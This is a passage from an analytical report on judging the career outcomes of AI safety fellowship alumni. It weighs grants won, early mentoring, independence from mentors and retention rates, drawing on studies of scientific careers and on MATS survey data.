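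Wang, Jones and Wang seem to have found the opposite. *Early-career setback and future career impact* (2019) compares 561 junior scientists who narrowly won an R01 grant with 623 who narrowly missed one. Among those who stayed active in the NIH system, both groups published about the same number of papers over ten years. But in the first five years, 16.1% of the papers by those who missed were among the most-cited 5% in their field and year, compared with 13.3% of the winners' papers. Those who missed also had about $290,000 less NIH money each.

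But applicants who narrowly missed a grant were more likely to leave. Wang and colleagues estimate that a near miss led to a 12.6% chance of disappearing from the NIH system for good.

Bol and colleagues counted money and professorships for everyone near the threshold, including those who gave up, while Wang and colleagues looked at citations, and only for people who carried on. Suppose 100 narrow winners and 100 narrow losers have equal ability, and 59 winners and 40 losers apply again, as in the Netherlands. If the losers who give up are mostly the ones whose research is going badly, the 40 who remain will have better records on average than the 59, even if rejection did nothing to improve their work. The winners will still collect more grants as a group, because more of them apply.

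Wang and colleagues tried to correct for this problem by removing narrow winners with few highly cited papers until both groups had lost the same share of people. The narrow losers were still ahead, so the researchers concluded that the setback itself had made people better.

In *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*, a team led by Vincent Traag of Leiden University has since tested both effects on 109,624 applications to six funders in Europe and Canada. Among applicants near the funding threshold who applied again, the rejected ones did have better-cited papers. But the difference disappeared when the team included those who hadn't reapplied. The team argues that removing weak winners can't fully fix the comparison if rejected applicants reapply only when their work is going well and winners reapply regardless. One of the paper's reviewers also noticed that the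 effect seemed to come from one funder, the Austrian Science Fund. So persisting after a rejection is probably a good sign about a person, but the rejection is unlikely to have made them better.

The Matthew effect replicated better, but it was much smaller than in the Netherlands. Near the threshold, 20% of early winners later won another grant from the same funder, compared with 18% of losers. Among all applicants the figures were 26% and 15%, so most of that gap reflects differences between winners and losers that existed before the award. Early winners applied again more often, but reviewers didn't give them higher scores when they did.

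A program that records only grants won will miss the fellows who applied, failed and tried again. At NCI, resubmissions made up a fifth of K99/R00 applications and two fifths of the awards. Asking alumni what they applied for as well as what they got would take little effort.

### Who gives grants to new AI safety researchers

No AI safety funder seems to have published a comparison of its grant winners with the applicants it rejected, so the biomedical and Dutch results are the best guide available. But AI safety grants are quite different, because many are small and the applications are short.

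The main source of grants for individuals is Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding*, which pays for graduate study, unpaid internships, independent study and similar steps towards a career in reducing catastrophic risks. Applicants send a proposal and a personal statement of up to 250 words each, with a budget, a CV and any transcripts. Applicants for Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety research grants first send a 300-word expression of interest, and the funder asks only the promising ones for a full proposal, according to Granted AI, a listings site.

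Coefficient Giving wants its career grants to make a difference, so it may turn down promising people who can get equivalent support elsewhere. A fellow who goes straight from MATS to a job at Anthropic has no reason to apply and probably wouldn't get a grant. Counting these grants could therefore make some of the strongest fellows look like the weakest. Counting K99/R00 awards could lead to the same mistake in biomedicine, where only 14.8% of the early-stage researchers who won an NCI R01 in 2020–21 had held one.

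Until this year, the other obvious place to apply was the Long-Term Future Fund, which has made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million in total. The average grant was a little over $40,000, less than half the cost of a six-month MATS extension. The fund is now closing, and its host, EA Funds, has started a Transformative AI Fund with about $1 million, which will typically make grants below $150,000. Longview Philanthropy is also closing its Emerging Challenges Fund, according to Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*.

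These changes make it hard to compare cohorts. The Long-Term Future Fund paid out 327 grants between January 2022 and April 2023, according to a report by Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, its managers at the time. That was about 20 a month, roughly four times its average rate over the rest of its history. The fund accepted 37.4% of applications in that period, while NCI's K99/R00 has accepted about 21% on average. A MATS fellow who finished in the summer of 2022 could apply to the fund during this period, but a fellow who finished this week can't apply to it.

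Grant funding may rise next. EA Funds is betting that "a lot of philanthropic money is about to arrive". If it does, alumni of every program will win more grants, including those from programs that have got worse.

Individual taste matters more when few people decide on a grant. On Manifund, a funding platform where individual regrantors choose what to support, one regrantor's largest recent grant was $100,000 to Forethought, a research organisation, and another's was $85,000 for a feature film about humanity gradually losing power to AI. Different funds may also share decision-makers, so grants from two funds may reflect one person's opinion of a fellow. For example, some managers of the Long-Term Future Fund plan to keep making grants part time through the AI Risk Mitigation Fund and Lightcone Commons, according to *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*.

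### When the program's funder also pays its alumni

Ryan Kidd of MATS describes the program as "well-funded by Coefficient Giving", which is also the largest source of grants that MATS alumni might apply for. If Coefficient Giving funds many alumni and then counts those grants as evidence that MATS works, it is partly using its own decisions to confirm its earlier decision to fund MATS.

Later grant decisions still provide some information, because a grantmaker who looks at a fellow a year after the program can see new work and may reach a different view. But the grantmaker is likely to share the opinions about good research that led the organisation to fund the program, may ask the fellow's mentor for a reference, and will see the fellowship on the CV. A larger budget for individual grants would also raise the number of alumni with grants, even if the alumni hadn't changed.

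Training organisations can also help assess grant applications, some of which may come from people they trained. BlueDot Impact runs introductory courses on AI safety. In May 2026, Coefficient Giving began assessing applications for its career grants jointly with BlueDot for a few weeks, but kept the final decision. One past recipient listed on the grants page had taken a BlueDot course before she applied.

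A program can also count its own judgement twice by treating the money it gives fellows as outside grants. MATS gives each fellow a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing during the main program, and more during the extension. None of this belongs in a count of grants won, because MATS itself decided to pay it.

The simplest check is to record who made each grant. Suppose 30 of a program's 100 alumni win a grant in one year, 24 of them from the program's own funder. The six outside grants are better evidence than the 24, so a review should report the two numbers separately. A funder could also remove the program's name from a sample of applications and ask a second reviewer to score them. If alumni score much lower without the name, their grants mostly show that the funder trusts the program.

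Even outside grants can overstate a program's effect if the program attracts people who were already doing well. Lawson McLean and colleagues found that neurosurgery departments with an NIH training grant later had 3.5 times as many R01 holders as departments without one. After they adjusted for each department's initial funding and number of R01 holders, the ratio fell to 1.07 (95% interval 0.45 to 2.56). The training grants may have helped a lot or not at all, and the raw ratio is not a reliable estimate of their effect.

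### Stipends, project grants and money to hire

A grant to a former fellow might pay for their living costs, a piece of research or other people's salaries, and these uses provide very different evidence about the fellow's leadership.

A stipend covers someone's living costs while they study or look for a direction. It shows that a funder finds the person promising, but the plan may hardly matter. Bryce Cai, a past recipient whom Coefficient Giving features, got three to six months of support to work through introductory AI safety projects. He dropped the plan when SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, offered him an internship, and he now works there full time. He estimates that his move into AI safety would have taken several months longer without the grant. That's a good result for a career grant, but it's weak evidence about whether he will one day direct other people's research. The closest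 equivalent in biomedicine is the F32, and only about a fifth of its holders went on to win an R01.

A project grant pays for research the applicant proposed, so it's better evidence that they can choose a question and persuade someone that it matters. But as with a first-author paper, the idea may have been the mentor's, especially if the project continues the fellowship. A funder can check by asking the fellow which other projects they considered and why they decided against them. A grant for a new topic, without the mentor as a co-applicant, is stronger evidence than one that extends the fellowship project.

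Money to hire others is the best sign of the three, because a research lead is by definition responsible for other people's work, and such a grant shows that a funder trusts the fellow with a team. The K99/R00 is the closest example, since its second phase pays for a new laboratory. Its holders were about three times as likely as F32 holders to win an R01. Some of that difference comes from career stage, so the case for this sign depends more on the definition of a research lead than on the data.

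Few fellows will have this kind of grant within three years. Winning one in AI safety often means starting an organisation, and EA Funds says there is much less support for that than for training people. Its new fund will mostly make grants too small to pay a team for long, although it says a first $25,000 often determines whether a pilot happens. Coefficient Giving's program for building up the field makes larger grants, averaging around $300,000 according to UC Santa Cruz's *Open call*. But those grants can also pay for career advice or coworking spaces, so winning one doesn't necessarily show that a fellow is leading research.

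Fellows who join a company may get a team without applying for a grant, so a funder should treat a manager's decision to let them hire as the same kind of evidence as a grant. Both show only that hiring is planned, but a year later the funder can check whether anyone took the job and who decides what they work on.

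## Supervising others and working apart from a mentor

Within a year or two, some fellows begin choosing their own questions and supervising others, on a small scale and often part time. Both are part of a research lead's job, so a funder can look for them as early signs. But supervising can mean anything from helping with exercises to running a team, and a fellow can stop working with a mentor without having ideas of their own.

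### Mentoring roles open to recent fellows

The table runs from the least demanding role to the most demanding.

| Role | What the person is responsible for | Who usually chooses the research direction |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching assistant on a course | Helping people learn known material | Nobody, as there is no new research |
| Project lead in a part-time program | A project of about three months with a few newcomers | The project lead |
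| Co-mentor in a fellowship | Part of the supervision of full-time fellows | Often a more senior mentor |
| Mentor with their own stream in a fellowship | A research agenda and the fellows working on it | The mentor |
| Manager of paid staff | Hiring people and answering for their work, often for years | The manager, or someone above them |

Co-mentoring is more demanding than leading a part-time project but may involve less independence, so a funder needs to know who chose the research question as well as who supervised the work.

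Part-time programs are the easiest place to start supervising. SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, matches mentors with people who want to try research for three months. SPAR typically accepts mentors with at least the experience of a late PhD student or a MATS scholar, so someone who has just finished MATS qualifies. It asks junior mentors to propose projects close to their existing research. The people they supervise work 5 to 20 hours a week and may never have done research. A fellow who leads a SPAR project has shown initiative and had some practice supervising, but the role doesn't show that senior researchers trust them with much.

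At AI Safety Camp, another part-time online program, research leads write their own questions for applicants, interview them and choose their teams. The camp says it looks for thoughtful people who might become well-known researchers, and that it doesn't compete with other programs for scarce mentors. The organisers commissioned Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, which estimated that 5–10% of participants plausibly become AI safety researchers. An estimate of how many of the camp's project leads go on to run research would be more useful here.

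A stream in a full-time fellowship is much harder to get. Filan and Kidd describe the process in *MATS mentor selection* (2025). For the winter of 2024–25, 87 people applied to be mentors and asked for 223 fellows in total, when MATS expected to take 80. Twelve outside advisors rated the applicants, with a median of four per applicant. MATS generally accepted those who averaged at least 7 out of 10, along with some between 5 and 7 who would broaden the range of research. For the following program, 115 people applied and 57 became mentors, according to MATS's *Summer 2025*.

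Hiring managers report a shortage of mentors despite these numbers, probably because plenty of people are willing to mentor but far fewer have the experience that programs want. When an alumnus gets a stream, several experienced people have usually judged their research worth building on. A second invitation can be better evidence than the first, because MATS also uses ratings from previous fellows and research managers to decide how many fellows a returning mentor should have.

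### Does early mentoring predict leadership?

No published study tests whether AI safety fellows who mentor early are more likely to become research leads. The best reason to expect this is that mentoring and leading research overlap so much. In biomedicine, last authorship was also associated with winning later grants, though some of those papers probably came after the grants.

Joseph Bloom, the team head at the UK AI Security Institute, fits the idea. According to MATS, he published a paper as a mentor at LASR, another AI safety research program. But he had also written a widely used software library for interpretability research, so he might have become a team head without mentoring. Other alumni may have mentored and then returned to working alone, and a website's list of successes won't include them.

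The number of mentoring places has also risen so fast that a count of alumni mentors doesn't mean much. SPAR offered 46 projects in spring 2025 and more than 130 a year later. Rocket, Gil and colleagues (2023) reported 15 mentors in MATS's summer 2023 program, and MATS had 100 by summer 2026. If alumni filled a fifth of the places in both years, the number of alumni mentors would have risen from 3 to 20, even if the newer alumni were no better at leading research. Mentoring may also involve less than it did, because some mentors now share projects.

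MATS doesn't seem to publish how many of its alumni return as mentors. The published analysis of its 2025 alumni survey covers papers, funding and employers but not supervision. MATS could produce a figure in an afternoon by comparing its list of mentors with its lists of past fellows. It should report what share of alumni are mentoring at a fixed time after their fellowship, broken down by the roles in the table, and how many places were available that year.

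MATS also has the records for a better test. It accepted some applicants whose ratings averaged between 5 and 7 and rejected others, and it could follow both groups for several years, much as Bol and colleagues followed people just above and below the cutoff for a Dutch grant. If the accepted applicants more often later led teams, mentoring might have helped them. The test would be rougher than the Dutch one, because MATS chose within this band partly by research area, and only a few of the applicants would be recent fellows.

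### Moving away from a mentor's questions

Someone can supervise well and still spend years on another person's agenda. *The independence paradox in scientific careers* (Xing, Sun and colleagues, 2024) is the largest study of how researchers move away from their mentors. It covers about 500,000 mentor-mentee pairs in chemistry, neuroscience and physics between 1960 and 2021, drawn from a crowd-sourced family tree of academics.

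For each pair, the researchers built a network of all the papers either person had written. They linked two papers if any later paper cited both, since papers cited together tend to cover similar subjects. An algorithm then sorted the network into clusters, and each cluster of at least ten papers counted as a topic. The mentor's primary topics are those where they published more than in their median topic, and the rest are secondary. A topic is new if only the mentee worked on it.

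They measured the distance between the two people's work by counting the links on the shortest path between each of the mentee's papers and each of the mentor's, and taking the average:

L = (1 / |E||R|) Σ d(e, r)

E is the set of the mentee's papers, R is the mentor's, and d(e, r) is the number of links between paper e and paper r. If the mentee has one paper and the mentor has two, one link and three links away from it, L is 2. If no path connects two papers, d(e, r) is the longest distance found in that network.

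In all three fields, mentees at a moderate distance from their mentors had the most citations, and those who stayed very close or went very far had fewer. Using citations to measure distance is risky when they are also the outcome, so Xing and colleagues repeated the analysis with a language model that compared titles and abstracts, and found the same pattern.

Mentees who reached the top fifth by citations and also overtook their mentor had typically first built their reputation in the mentor's secondary topics, then added new ones. Only about 3% to 6% of all mentees overtook their mentor in the mentor's primary topics. An AI safety fellow might do something similar to the successful mentees by taking up a question that their mentor finds interesting but has no time for.

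Mentees who wrote many papers with their mentor tended to have lower impact later. Among mentees with careers of at least 30 years, this was true in chemistry and neuroscience for joint papers written after the first five years, and in physics for those written during the first five years. Mentees who shared more collaborators with their mentor tended to have higher impact in all three fields. Mentees seem to do best when they keep the mentor's contacts but write less with the mentor.

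The sample includes only scientists with at least 20 papers. If 100 young researchers left their mentor's field early, and 80 failed and quit while 20 did very well, the study would include only the 20, and early independence would look like good advice. The bias could also go the other way, if people who stay too close to their mentors are more likely to leave research. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that they can't count people who tried to become independent early and then left.

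The distance is also measured over a whole career, so it can't show how far a fellow should have moved after two years. The study's timelines suggest that a fellow who is still close to their mentor's work by then is on a normal path. In the first ten years, mentees generally gained less impact from new topics than from either kind of topic they shared with their mentor, and new topics brought more impact than the mentor's primary ones only after about 20 years.

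### Co-author networks of physicists who became group leaders

She and colleagues followed the networks of 35,708 physicists from the fifth to the fifteenth year of their careers. They measured how many people each physicist had written with, and how many of those co-authors had also written with one another, which they call clustering. Clustering is high for someone whose co-authors all work in one laboratory and low for someone with one collaborator in each of ten places. People who publish more collect more co-authors, so the researchers compared each physicist's network with what their number of papers would predict.

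They found ten network patterns. The physicists most likely to become principal investigators started with loosely connected co-authors, then gained more co-authors than expected while the group became more tightly connected. Those who started in tight groups did better if those groups loosened fairly quickly, so the more successful patterns had moderate clustering by year 15. Physicists who moved between countries were also more likely to become principal investigators, even among those with the same network pattern.

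Among physicists whose co-author networks were becoming looser, those who added fewer co-authors than expected were more likely to become principal investigators than those who added more.

The method is also partly circular. An algorithm divided the physicists into two groups by their networks, and the researchers checked whether the groups differed in at least one outcome, such as becoming a principal investigator or being cited. They kept dividing only where they found a difference. Differences in these outcomes between the final patterns are therefore much less surprising than if the researchers had fixed the patterns first and tested them on other physicists.

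Leading a group could also cause the network pattern. A new group leader takes on students, who write papers with the leader and with each other, so the leader's network grows and its members become more connected. The data also begin in year 5, after a funder has had to make several renewal decisions. For a fellow two years out, a few co-authors who don't all know the mentor would fit the successful pattern, but this study is weak evidence that having them predicts anything.

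### Why a study of successes can't validate a sign

*Becoming Biomedical Faculty* (Hijara, Jones and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest account of how young scientists find their own research questions. The team analysed 393 interviews with 40 people who later obtained faculty posts at research-intensive institutions. They interviewed each person every year during training, so the accounts don't rely on decades-old memories.

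The study distinguishes independence from having a niche. Independence means having the skill, opportunity and desire to design and run original projects. A niche is a well-defined line of research that a person can take to their own laboratory. Someone can run every experiment without help and still have no niche if the work belongs to their supervisor's program. Of the 40, 37 showed high independence during their PhD or postdoc, and 37 had found a niche by the end of their training, including 15 who found it only as postdocs.

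These niches were usually branches of the supervisor's work. People became expert in the supervisor's subject, explored a related topic and then negotiated who could keep it. One postdoc, called Ariana in the study, worried that others in the laboratory could continue working on her discovery even if she and her supervisor agreed that it was hers. A K99/R00 award later helped her define her own line of research. AI safety fellows rarely need to take equipment or cell lines with them, but they may still have to agree with a mentor on who follows up a result.

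Nearly everyone who succeeded had a niche, but whether a niche predicts success depends on how many unsuccessful people also had one. The wider project includes 52 people who wanted this career when they finished their PhD and didn't get it, and the team is still studying them. The table shows two hypothetical results for that group.

| If this many of the 52 had a niche | Share with a niche who got a post | Share without a niche who got a post |
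|---|---|---|
| 48 | 37 of 85 (44%) | 3 of 7 (43%) |
| 26 | 37 of 63 (59%) | 3 of 29 (10%) |

A funder would learn nothing from a niche in the first case, but in the second it would be one of the best signs in this report. The 40 interviews are equally consistent with both. The team also knew that all 40 people had succeeded before it judged how independent they had been, which may have made its judgments more generous.

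Studies with a comparison group give some reason to expect a result closer to the second. Hijara and colleagues cite French research in which PhD students with a distinct line of research were more likely to go on to academic careers. But the interviews are better evidence against supposed requirements, because one person who succeeded without a credential shows that it isn't required. Only 11 of the 40 had a first-author paper in *Cell*, *Nature* or *Science*, and 13 had won neither a training fellowship nor an award for moving to a faculty post.

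The team originally recorded supervising and mentoring too, but then focused on independence and niches, partly because people reached these by individual routes and not as an inevitable result of their training. If nearly every postdoc ends up supervising a student, supervision can't be used to tell future leaders from anyone else. The same could happen in AI safety if part-time programs keep adding places for mentors.

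### When the mentor opens the doors

A fellow with a famous mentor may do well because of the mentor's name, contacts and references. *Achieving competitive advantage in academia through early career coauthorship with top scientists* (Li, Aste and colleagues, 2019) studied 22,601 researchers in cell biology, chemistry, neuroscience and physics. It defined a top scientist as someone in the most-cited 5% of their discipline that year, and checked which researchers had coauthored a paper with one in the first three years of their careers.

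The difference was large for people with no other obvious advantage, meaning those outside the top tenth for early papers, early citations and the prestige of their institutions. Of those who had written with a top scientist, 27.2% were top scientists themselves in their twentieth year, compared with 15.7% of those who had not. For people in the top tenth on all three measures, writing with a top scientist made no difference.

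Li and colleagues also paired researchers who had similar early papers, citations and institutions. In each pair, only one had written a paper with a top scientist. Those researchers' later papers were cited more in all four fields. In physics, for example, their papers averaged 10.1 citations, compared with 8.6 for the other group. They also went on to write with more top scientists, so one collaboration may have led to others.

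But top scientists can choose whom they work with, and they may notice ability that a three-year publication record doesn't show. The researchers say they can't rule this out. Their sample also includes only people who kept publishing for at least 20 years, so it leaves out anyone who had an eminent co-author but stopped publishing sooner.

The two explanations have different implications for a funder. If famous mentors choose better people, having one is a sign of ability. If they help fellows by making introductions for them, having one still helps predict who will lead, but a program could produce more leads by giving the same introductions to fellows with less well-known mentors. When MATS surveyed alumni about how the program had helped them, better skills came up most often, with 32 mentions, but 24 mentioned professional connections and 21 mentioned a reference from their mentor. Many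 alumni evidently believe both explanations are partly true.

*Mentorship resources and citation-elite journal publication trajectories after training* (Zeng, Bu and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens after the mentor steps back. The researchers studied 239,931 mentor–mentee pairs in the biosciences who had written at least one paper together. They tracked how often the mentee later published in a group of highly cited journals, which they say is not a measure of independence.

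During training, people who published in these journals tended to write a larger share of their papers with their mentor. But the mentor's share of a trainee's papers had a slightly negative rank correlation (-0.10) with output in the first five years after training, and a correlation of about zero with output over 20 years. Among those who published in these journals at all in the first five years, a share 10 percentage points higher went with about 4% less output. The correlation was 0.82 for the trainee's own earlier rate of publishing in the same journals and 0.17 for the mentor's h-index.

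Heavy co-authorship with a mentor is at most a mild warning sign, and a funder shouldn't hold it against a fellow in the first year, when it may only mean the mentor is doing their job. Like Xing and colleagues, Zeng and colleagues found that keeping up with the mentor's circle was associated with doing well. In the Zeng study, mentees who still wrote with more of their old co-authors in the first three years after training published more in years 4 to 10.

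### A check after 18 months

Eighteen months after the main fellowship ends, a program can list the papers each fellow has posted since the fellowship and calculate the share that don't have the original mentor as an author. By then, even a 12-month extension has been over for several months.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Papers since the fellowship | 5 | 3 |
| Papers without the original mentor | 1 | 2 |
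| Share without the mentor | 20% | 67% |

Ana has already done a small version of a research lead's job. Her one paper without her mentor came from a SPAR project that she proposed, on a question her mentor had mentioned but never pursued. She supervised three people and was last author. Ben looks more independent, but if he joined a company where his new manager chose both topics and he was a middle author each time, he has exchanged one supervisor for another and hasn't yet led research himself.

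For each paper without the mentor, the program should therefore ask who chose the question, whether another senior person directed the work, and whether the fellow supervised anyone. This takes a few minutes because each fellow has only one or two such papers. The answers matter more than the percentage, which is very unstable with so few papers. One more paper with his old mentor would lower Ben's percentage from 67% to 50%.

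A higher share isn't always better either. A fellow at 100% may have lost touch with a mentor who could still help, and one at 0% may have joined the mentor's team and now lead half of it. If a fellow has no papers, the program should leave the share blank and ask the same questions about their current project. If it recorded a zero instead, it would class everyone whose employer doesn't publish as dependent on their mentor.

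## Staying in the field

Retention, the share of past fellows who still work on AI safety, is the career outcome that programs report most, probably because it is easy to measure. A program can check it within a year with one survey question or a look at LinkedIn, whereas finding out who chose a former fellow's research question takes a conversation.

People can only become AI safety research leads if they stay in the field or return to it. But most people who stay will never lead, because the field also employs engineers, policy analysts, research managers and researchers who work on other people's questions.

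### What programs report

In its autumn 2025 call for applications, MATS said that 80% of the alumni who graduated before 2025 were working on AI safety or security, and that 10% had co-founded still-active start-ups in the field. In a forum post for the next call, MATS left out the pre-2025 cutoff and wrote that "about 80% of alumni" work in the field, next to a total of 446 fellows. Eric Dhan, who works on operations at MATS, kept the cutoff in an email about the same call.

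The forum post suggests that about 357 people stayed in the field. With the cutoff, the group is probably about 280 alumni, if the first four programs had 157 and the next two had the 126 listed in the MATS selection analysis, and 80% of that group would be only about 225 people. None of the three announcements explains how MATS collected the 80% figure or whether it includes people without a job.

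Of the 72 respondents to MATS's 2024 survey, 49% had a job or internship in AI alignment or control, two branches of technical safety research, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. MATS first reports these two groups together, as 78%. So 21 of the 56 people who had stayed in the field had no job or internship in it.

Independent researchers choose their own questions, as research leads do, but some are independent only because nobody has hired them. One respondent called the work "incredibly grueling and lonesome". Another had been applying for safety jobs for years and found living on short-term grants too stressful.

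*Where do AI safety fellows go?* has the largest dataset, drawn from the LinkedIn profiles of 647 current and former fellows across nine programs. It found that 72 of them (11.1%) had gone on to another fellowship. The share was 6.9% for MATS and 20.2% for ERA, a smaller program that seems to be a feeder for the others. The true share is probably higher, because the dataset includes current fellows, who have had no chance to start another program.

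The compiler thought it inefficient for fellows to do several fellowships, while a commenter compared it to undergraduates trying several internships. A fellow in a second fellowship has stayed in the field but is still in training. Pivotal, a London program with 129 alumni, lists Anthropic's fellowship among the places where its alumni have gone to work.

The same compiler estimated that around 80% of the alumni still work in AI safety, but made the estimate quickly, using AI tools and personal judgement, and asks readers to treat it as rough. The profiles cover perhaps a third to a half of all alumni. For MATS, the compiler found 218 people when the program claimed 446. As a commenter points out, people who have left the field may no longer mention the fellowship on their profiles, although some senior researchers may also remove it to avoid messages from strangers. The estimate is close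 to the 78% in the 2024 survey, but that isn't strong confirmation, because both methods are likely to miss people who have left.

Other programs published figures in 2026. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream* reports that over 80% of the first cohort of Astra, a fellowship in Berkeley, now work full time in AI safety, at organisations including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. According to a forum announcement, *Astra fellowship apply by May 3rd*, 80% "landed" full-time roles after the program. Someone who took a safety job and quit six months later would count under the second wording but not the first. Neither source gives the cohort's size. Pivotal names employers and three organisations that alumni founded, but gives no rate.

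### How one cohort can be 80% or 50%

Programs have to decide whether safety work at an AI company counts as staying in the field. MATS and Constellation both include it. That is reasonable for this report's purpose, since a person can lead safety research at Anthropic as well as at a nonprofit. It is harder to decide which jobs are safety work. Three alumni of the early MATS programs said in the 2024 survey that they worked on AI capabilities, which means helping to make AI systems more powerful. One described the job as "Alignment and pretraining at Anthropic" (pretraining is the stage in which a language model learns from huge amounts of text). Another worked with safety start-ups at an incubator. Either of these two could reasonably have answered that they worked on safety.

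The survey's statistics include only one of the three because the other two answered late, so the published share in capabilities work is 1.4%. The late replies also suggest that people who had moved away from safety were slower to respond, and others like them may never have responded. In a 2026 comment under *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, someone from MATS writes that its long-term career data show eight alumni in safety roles for every one in capabilities, compared with 35 to one in the survey. The two figures may cover different cohorts and define the roles differently, but we would expect a gap this large if people in capabilities jobs tend to ignore surveys about alignment careers.

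Non-respondents can change the retention rate more than any definition of "staying in the field" can. In the 2024 survey, 56 people had stayed and about 85 alumni didn't answer. If all 85 had left the field, retention was 36%, and if all of them had stayed, it was 90%. The true rate is probably well inside that range, but the survey can't narrow it down.

The date of the survey matters too. ARENA, a five-week course in London that teaches technical skills for AI safety, surveyed its 26 participants on the last day of its summer 2026 program. Six had a confirmed full-time safety job, six were in a hiring process, eight were applying, five planned to apply and one was heading for a neighbouring field. ARENA could have reported that 23% of participants were staying in the field if it counted only confirmed jobs, or 96% if it also counted people who were seeking one or planned to. All six people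 with jobs had secured them before the course began, so the course can't have got them hired. A year later more of the 26 will probably have jobs, and some may have given up looking.

The next table uses an invented cohort of 100 fellows, of whom 70 answer a survey after one year. Of those 70, 30 have safety jobs at nonprofits, universities or government bodies, 10 are on safety teams at AI companies, 16 are studying independently or doing another fellowship, and 14 have left the field. The program then looks up the 30 who didn't answer and finds that 10 have safety jobs, 3 of them at AI companies.

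| What counts as staying | Out of whom | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Any safety work or study | Respondents | 56 of 70 (80%) |
| A safety job | Respondents | 40 of 70 (57%) |
| Any safety work or study, with non-respondents treated as gone | Everyone | 56 of 100 (56%) |
| A safety job, after looking up non-respondents | Everyone | 50 of 100 (50%) |
| The same, but excluding AI companies | Everyone | 37 of 100 (37%) |

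Every row accurately describes the same people, so a funder who compares one program's 80% with another's 50% may only be comparing their counting methods. The 50% figure is the most useful of the five for spotting future research leads, because it covers the whole cohort and includes companies. However, it leaves out independent researchers, a few of whom may later build teams. A program can avoid misleading comparisons by publishing the count in each category, including the people it couldn't find.

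### An implausible table

The 2025 MATS alumni survey got 123 responses. The MATS selection analysis, whose standing is uncertain, breaks down 106 of them by cohort. It reports that 83% to 100% of respondents in each cohort work at an AI safety organisation, and 50% to 100% work at a frontier lab (a company that builds the most advanced AI models).

The percentages imply that, across the cohorts, about 101 of the 106 respondents are at safety organisations and 86 are at frontier labs, so at least 81 would have to be counted in both columns. That might be possible if the analyst counted every frontier lab as a safety organisation. But about four in five respondents would then be working at the labs, which is hard to believe of a program that also sends people to nonprofits, universities and governments. The table also lists all 18 people in the most recent group as being at frontier labs,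 though they had only just finished the main program.

The summary on the same page puts the share at safety organisations at "50–80%+", but no group in the table is below 83%. The most likely explanation is that the analyst made a mistake when sorting written answers about employers into categories. The survey's acknowledged bias towards successful alumni can't explain the contradiction. Funders shouldn't use either employer column until MATS checks the original answers.

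### Why high retention can't pick out future leads

Suppose 10 fellows in a cohort of 100 will become research leads, and all 10 stay in the field. The table shows how much a funder would learn about one fellow from knowing that they stayed. The AUC counts a pair as half, the same as a guess, when both people stayed or both left.

| Fellows who stay | Chance that someone who stayed will lead | AUC |
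|---|---|---|
| 50 of 100 | 20% | 0.78 |
| 80 of 100 | 12.5% | 0.61 |
| 95 of 100 | 10.5% | 0.53 |

At 80% retention, learning that a fellow has stayed raises the chance that they will lead from 10% to 12.5%. At 95% retention, it barely changes that chance. Both estimates are upper limits because they assume that no future lead leaves the field. A narrower definition of staying would better distinguish future leads from other fellows only if the future leads still met it. If four of the ten future leads worked at AI companies, a definition that excluded companies would miss all four.

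Leaving the field is more informative than staying in it. Under these assumptions, a fellow who has left cannot become a research lead, so a funder choosing whom to support next can rule out those who left and use other signs to choose among the rest. Having founded something narrows the pool more than having stayed, since by MATS's figure only one in ten alumni have done so, but not every founder leads research.

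### Postdocs who left academia

The best large study of early retention in science is *Where postdoctoral journeys lead* (Duan, Memon and colleagues, 2024), which combined a database of publications with career histories from a professional networking site. Its sample was 45,572 people who had gone from a PhD to a postdoc and then to either a faculty post or a job outside academia. Of these, 41% left academia.

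The researchers defined a hit paper as one that reached the top 5% of its field by citations in any year before its author's first faculty job. A new faculty post therefore can't have produced the hit, though it could have raised Michelson's counts of last-author papers. Times Higher Education's *Postdoc publications ‘more important for career than PhD success’* (2025) gives the percentages.

| | Stayed in academia, with a hit as a postdoc | Stayed in academia, without one |
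|---|---|---|
| Had a hit during the PhD | 67% | 59% |
| No hit during the PhD | 66% | 59% |

A hit during the PhD made no difference to whether people stayed, while people who had a hit as a postdoc were seven or eight percentage points more likely to stay. Even that is little help for most people, because only a small minority of postdocs can have had a hit, given that the overall rate of staying was 59%, the same as for postdocs without one. A third of the postdocs who had a hit still left.

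People who published more as postdocs than they had as PhD students were also more likely to get a faculty post. This may be partly because postdocs who have already decided to work in industry have less reason to finish papers. For fellowships, the results suggest that what people do after the program may predict whether they stay in the field better than what they did before it, although academic careers are a loose comparison.

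Petter Holme, who led the study, told Physics World that there are many more postdocs than faculty positions. The number of jobs therefore largely determines how many people have to leave, and papers only help determine which people. AI safety probably works similarly. If companies and nonprofits hire heavily in one year, every program's retention will rise. The closure of the Long-Term Future Fund could lower retention among independent researchers, even if the fellows are as good as before.

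Staying in academia doesn't make someone a research lead either. *Postdoctoral T32 training is correlated with obtaining an academic primarily research faculty position* found that fewer than half of the postdocs at one research university stayed in academia, and fewer than a quarter got primarily research faculty posts.

Staying for much longer does distinguish productive researchers. *Estimates of the Continuously Publishing Core in the Scientific Workforce* reports that researchers who published every year from 1996 to 2011 were authors on 41.7% of all the papers it covered. But identifying them takes 16 years, and among people with fewer than 50 papers, those who had published every year were cited no more than those who had missed a year.

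### What leaving means

Scientists who leave universities often stay in research. Tregellas, Smucny and colleagues note in *Predicting academic career outcomes by predoctoral publication record* (2018) that the vast majority of people with science PhDs end up in industry or government. Youyou and Feng add in *Rethinking postdoc careers through the science of science* (2025) that jobs outside academia often come with permanent contracts and better prospects, so some of the 41% may have had the best offers. Like Michelson's unfunded group, the 41% may include people who lead research in industry.

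AI safety has fewer cases of exactly this kind, because its programs already count jobs in companies and government. Its unclear cases involve people working at the edge of the subject. ERA's *Alumni outcomes* features a former fellow who did research at the Centre for the Governance of AI and now works on AI governance at Microsoft. Most programs would say that she has stayed, but whether she could become a research lead depends on whether her job involves research. In the 2024 MATS survey, one respondent was a postdoc on an unrelated subject who thought about alignment in their spare time. By most definitions they have left the field, but they are still getting research training and could come back. Another respondent planned to work on AI policy in the US government, and may do a great deal for AI safety without ever directing research.

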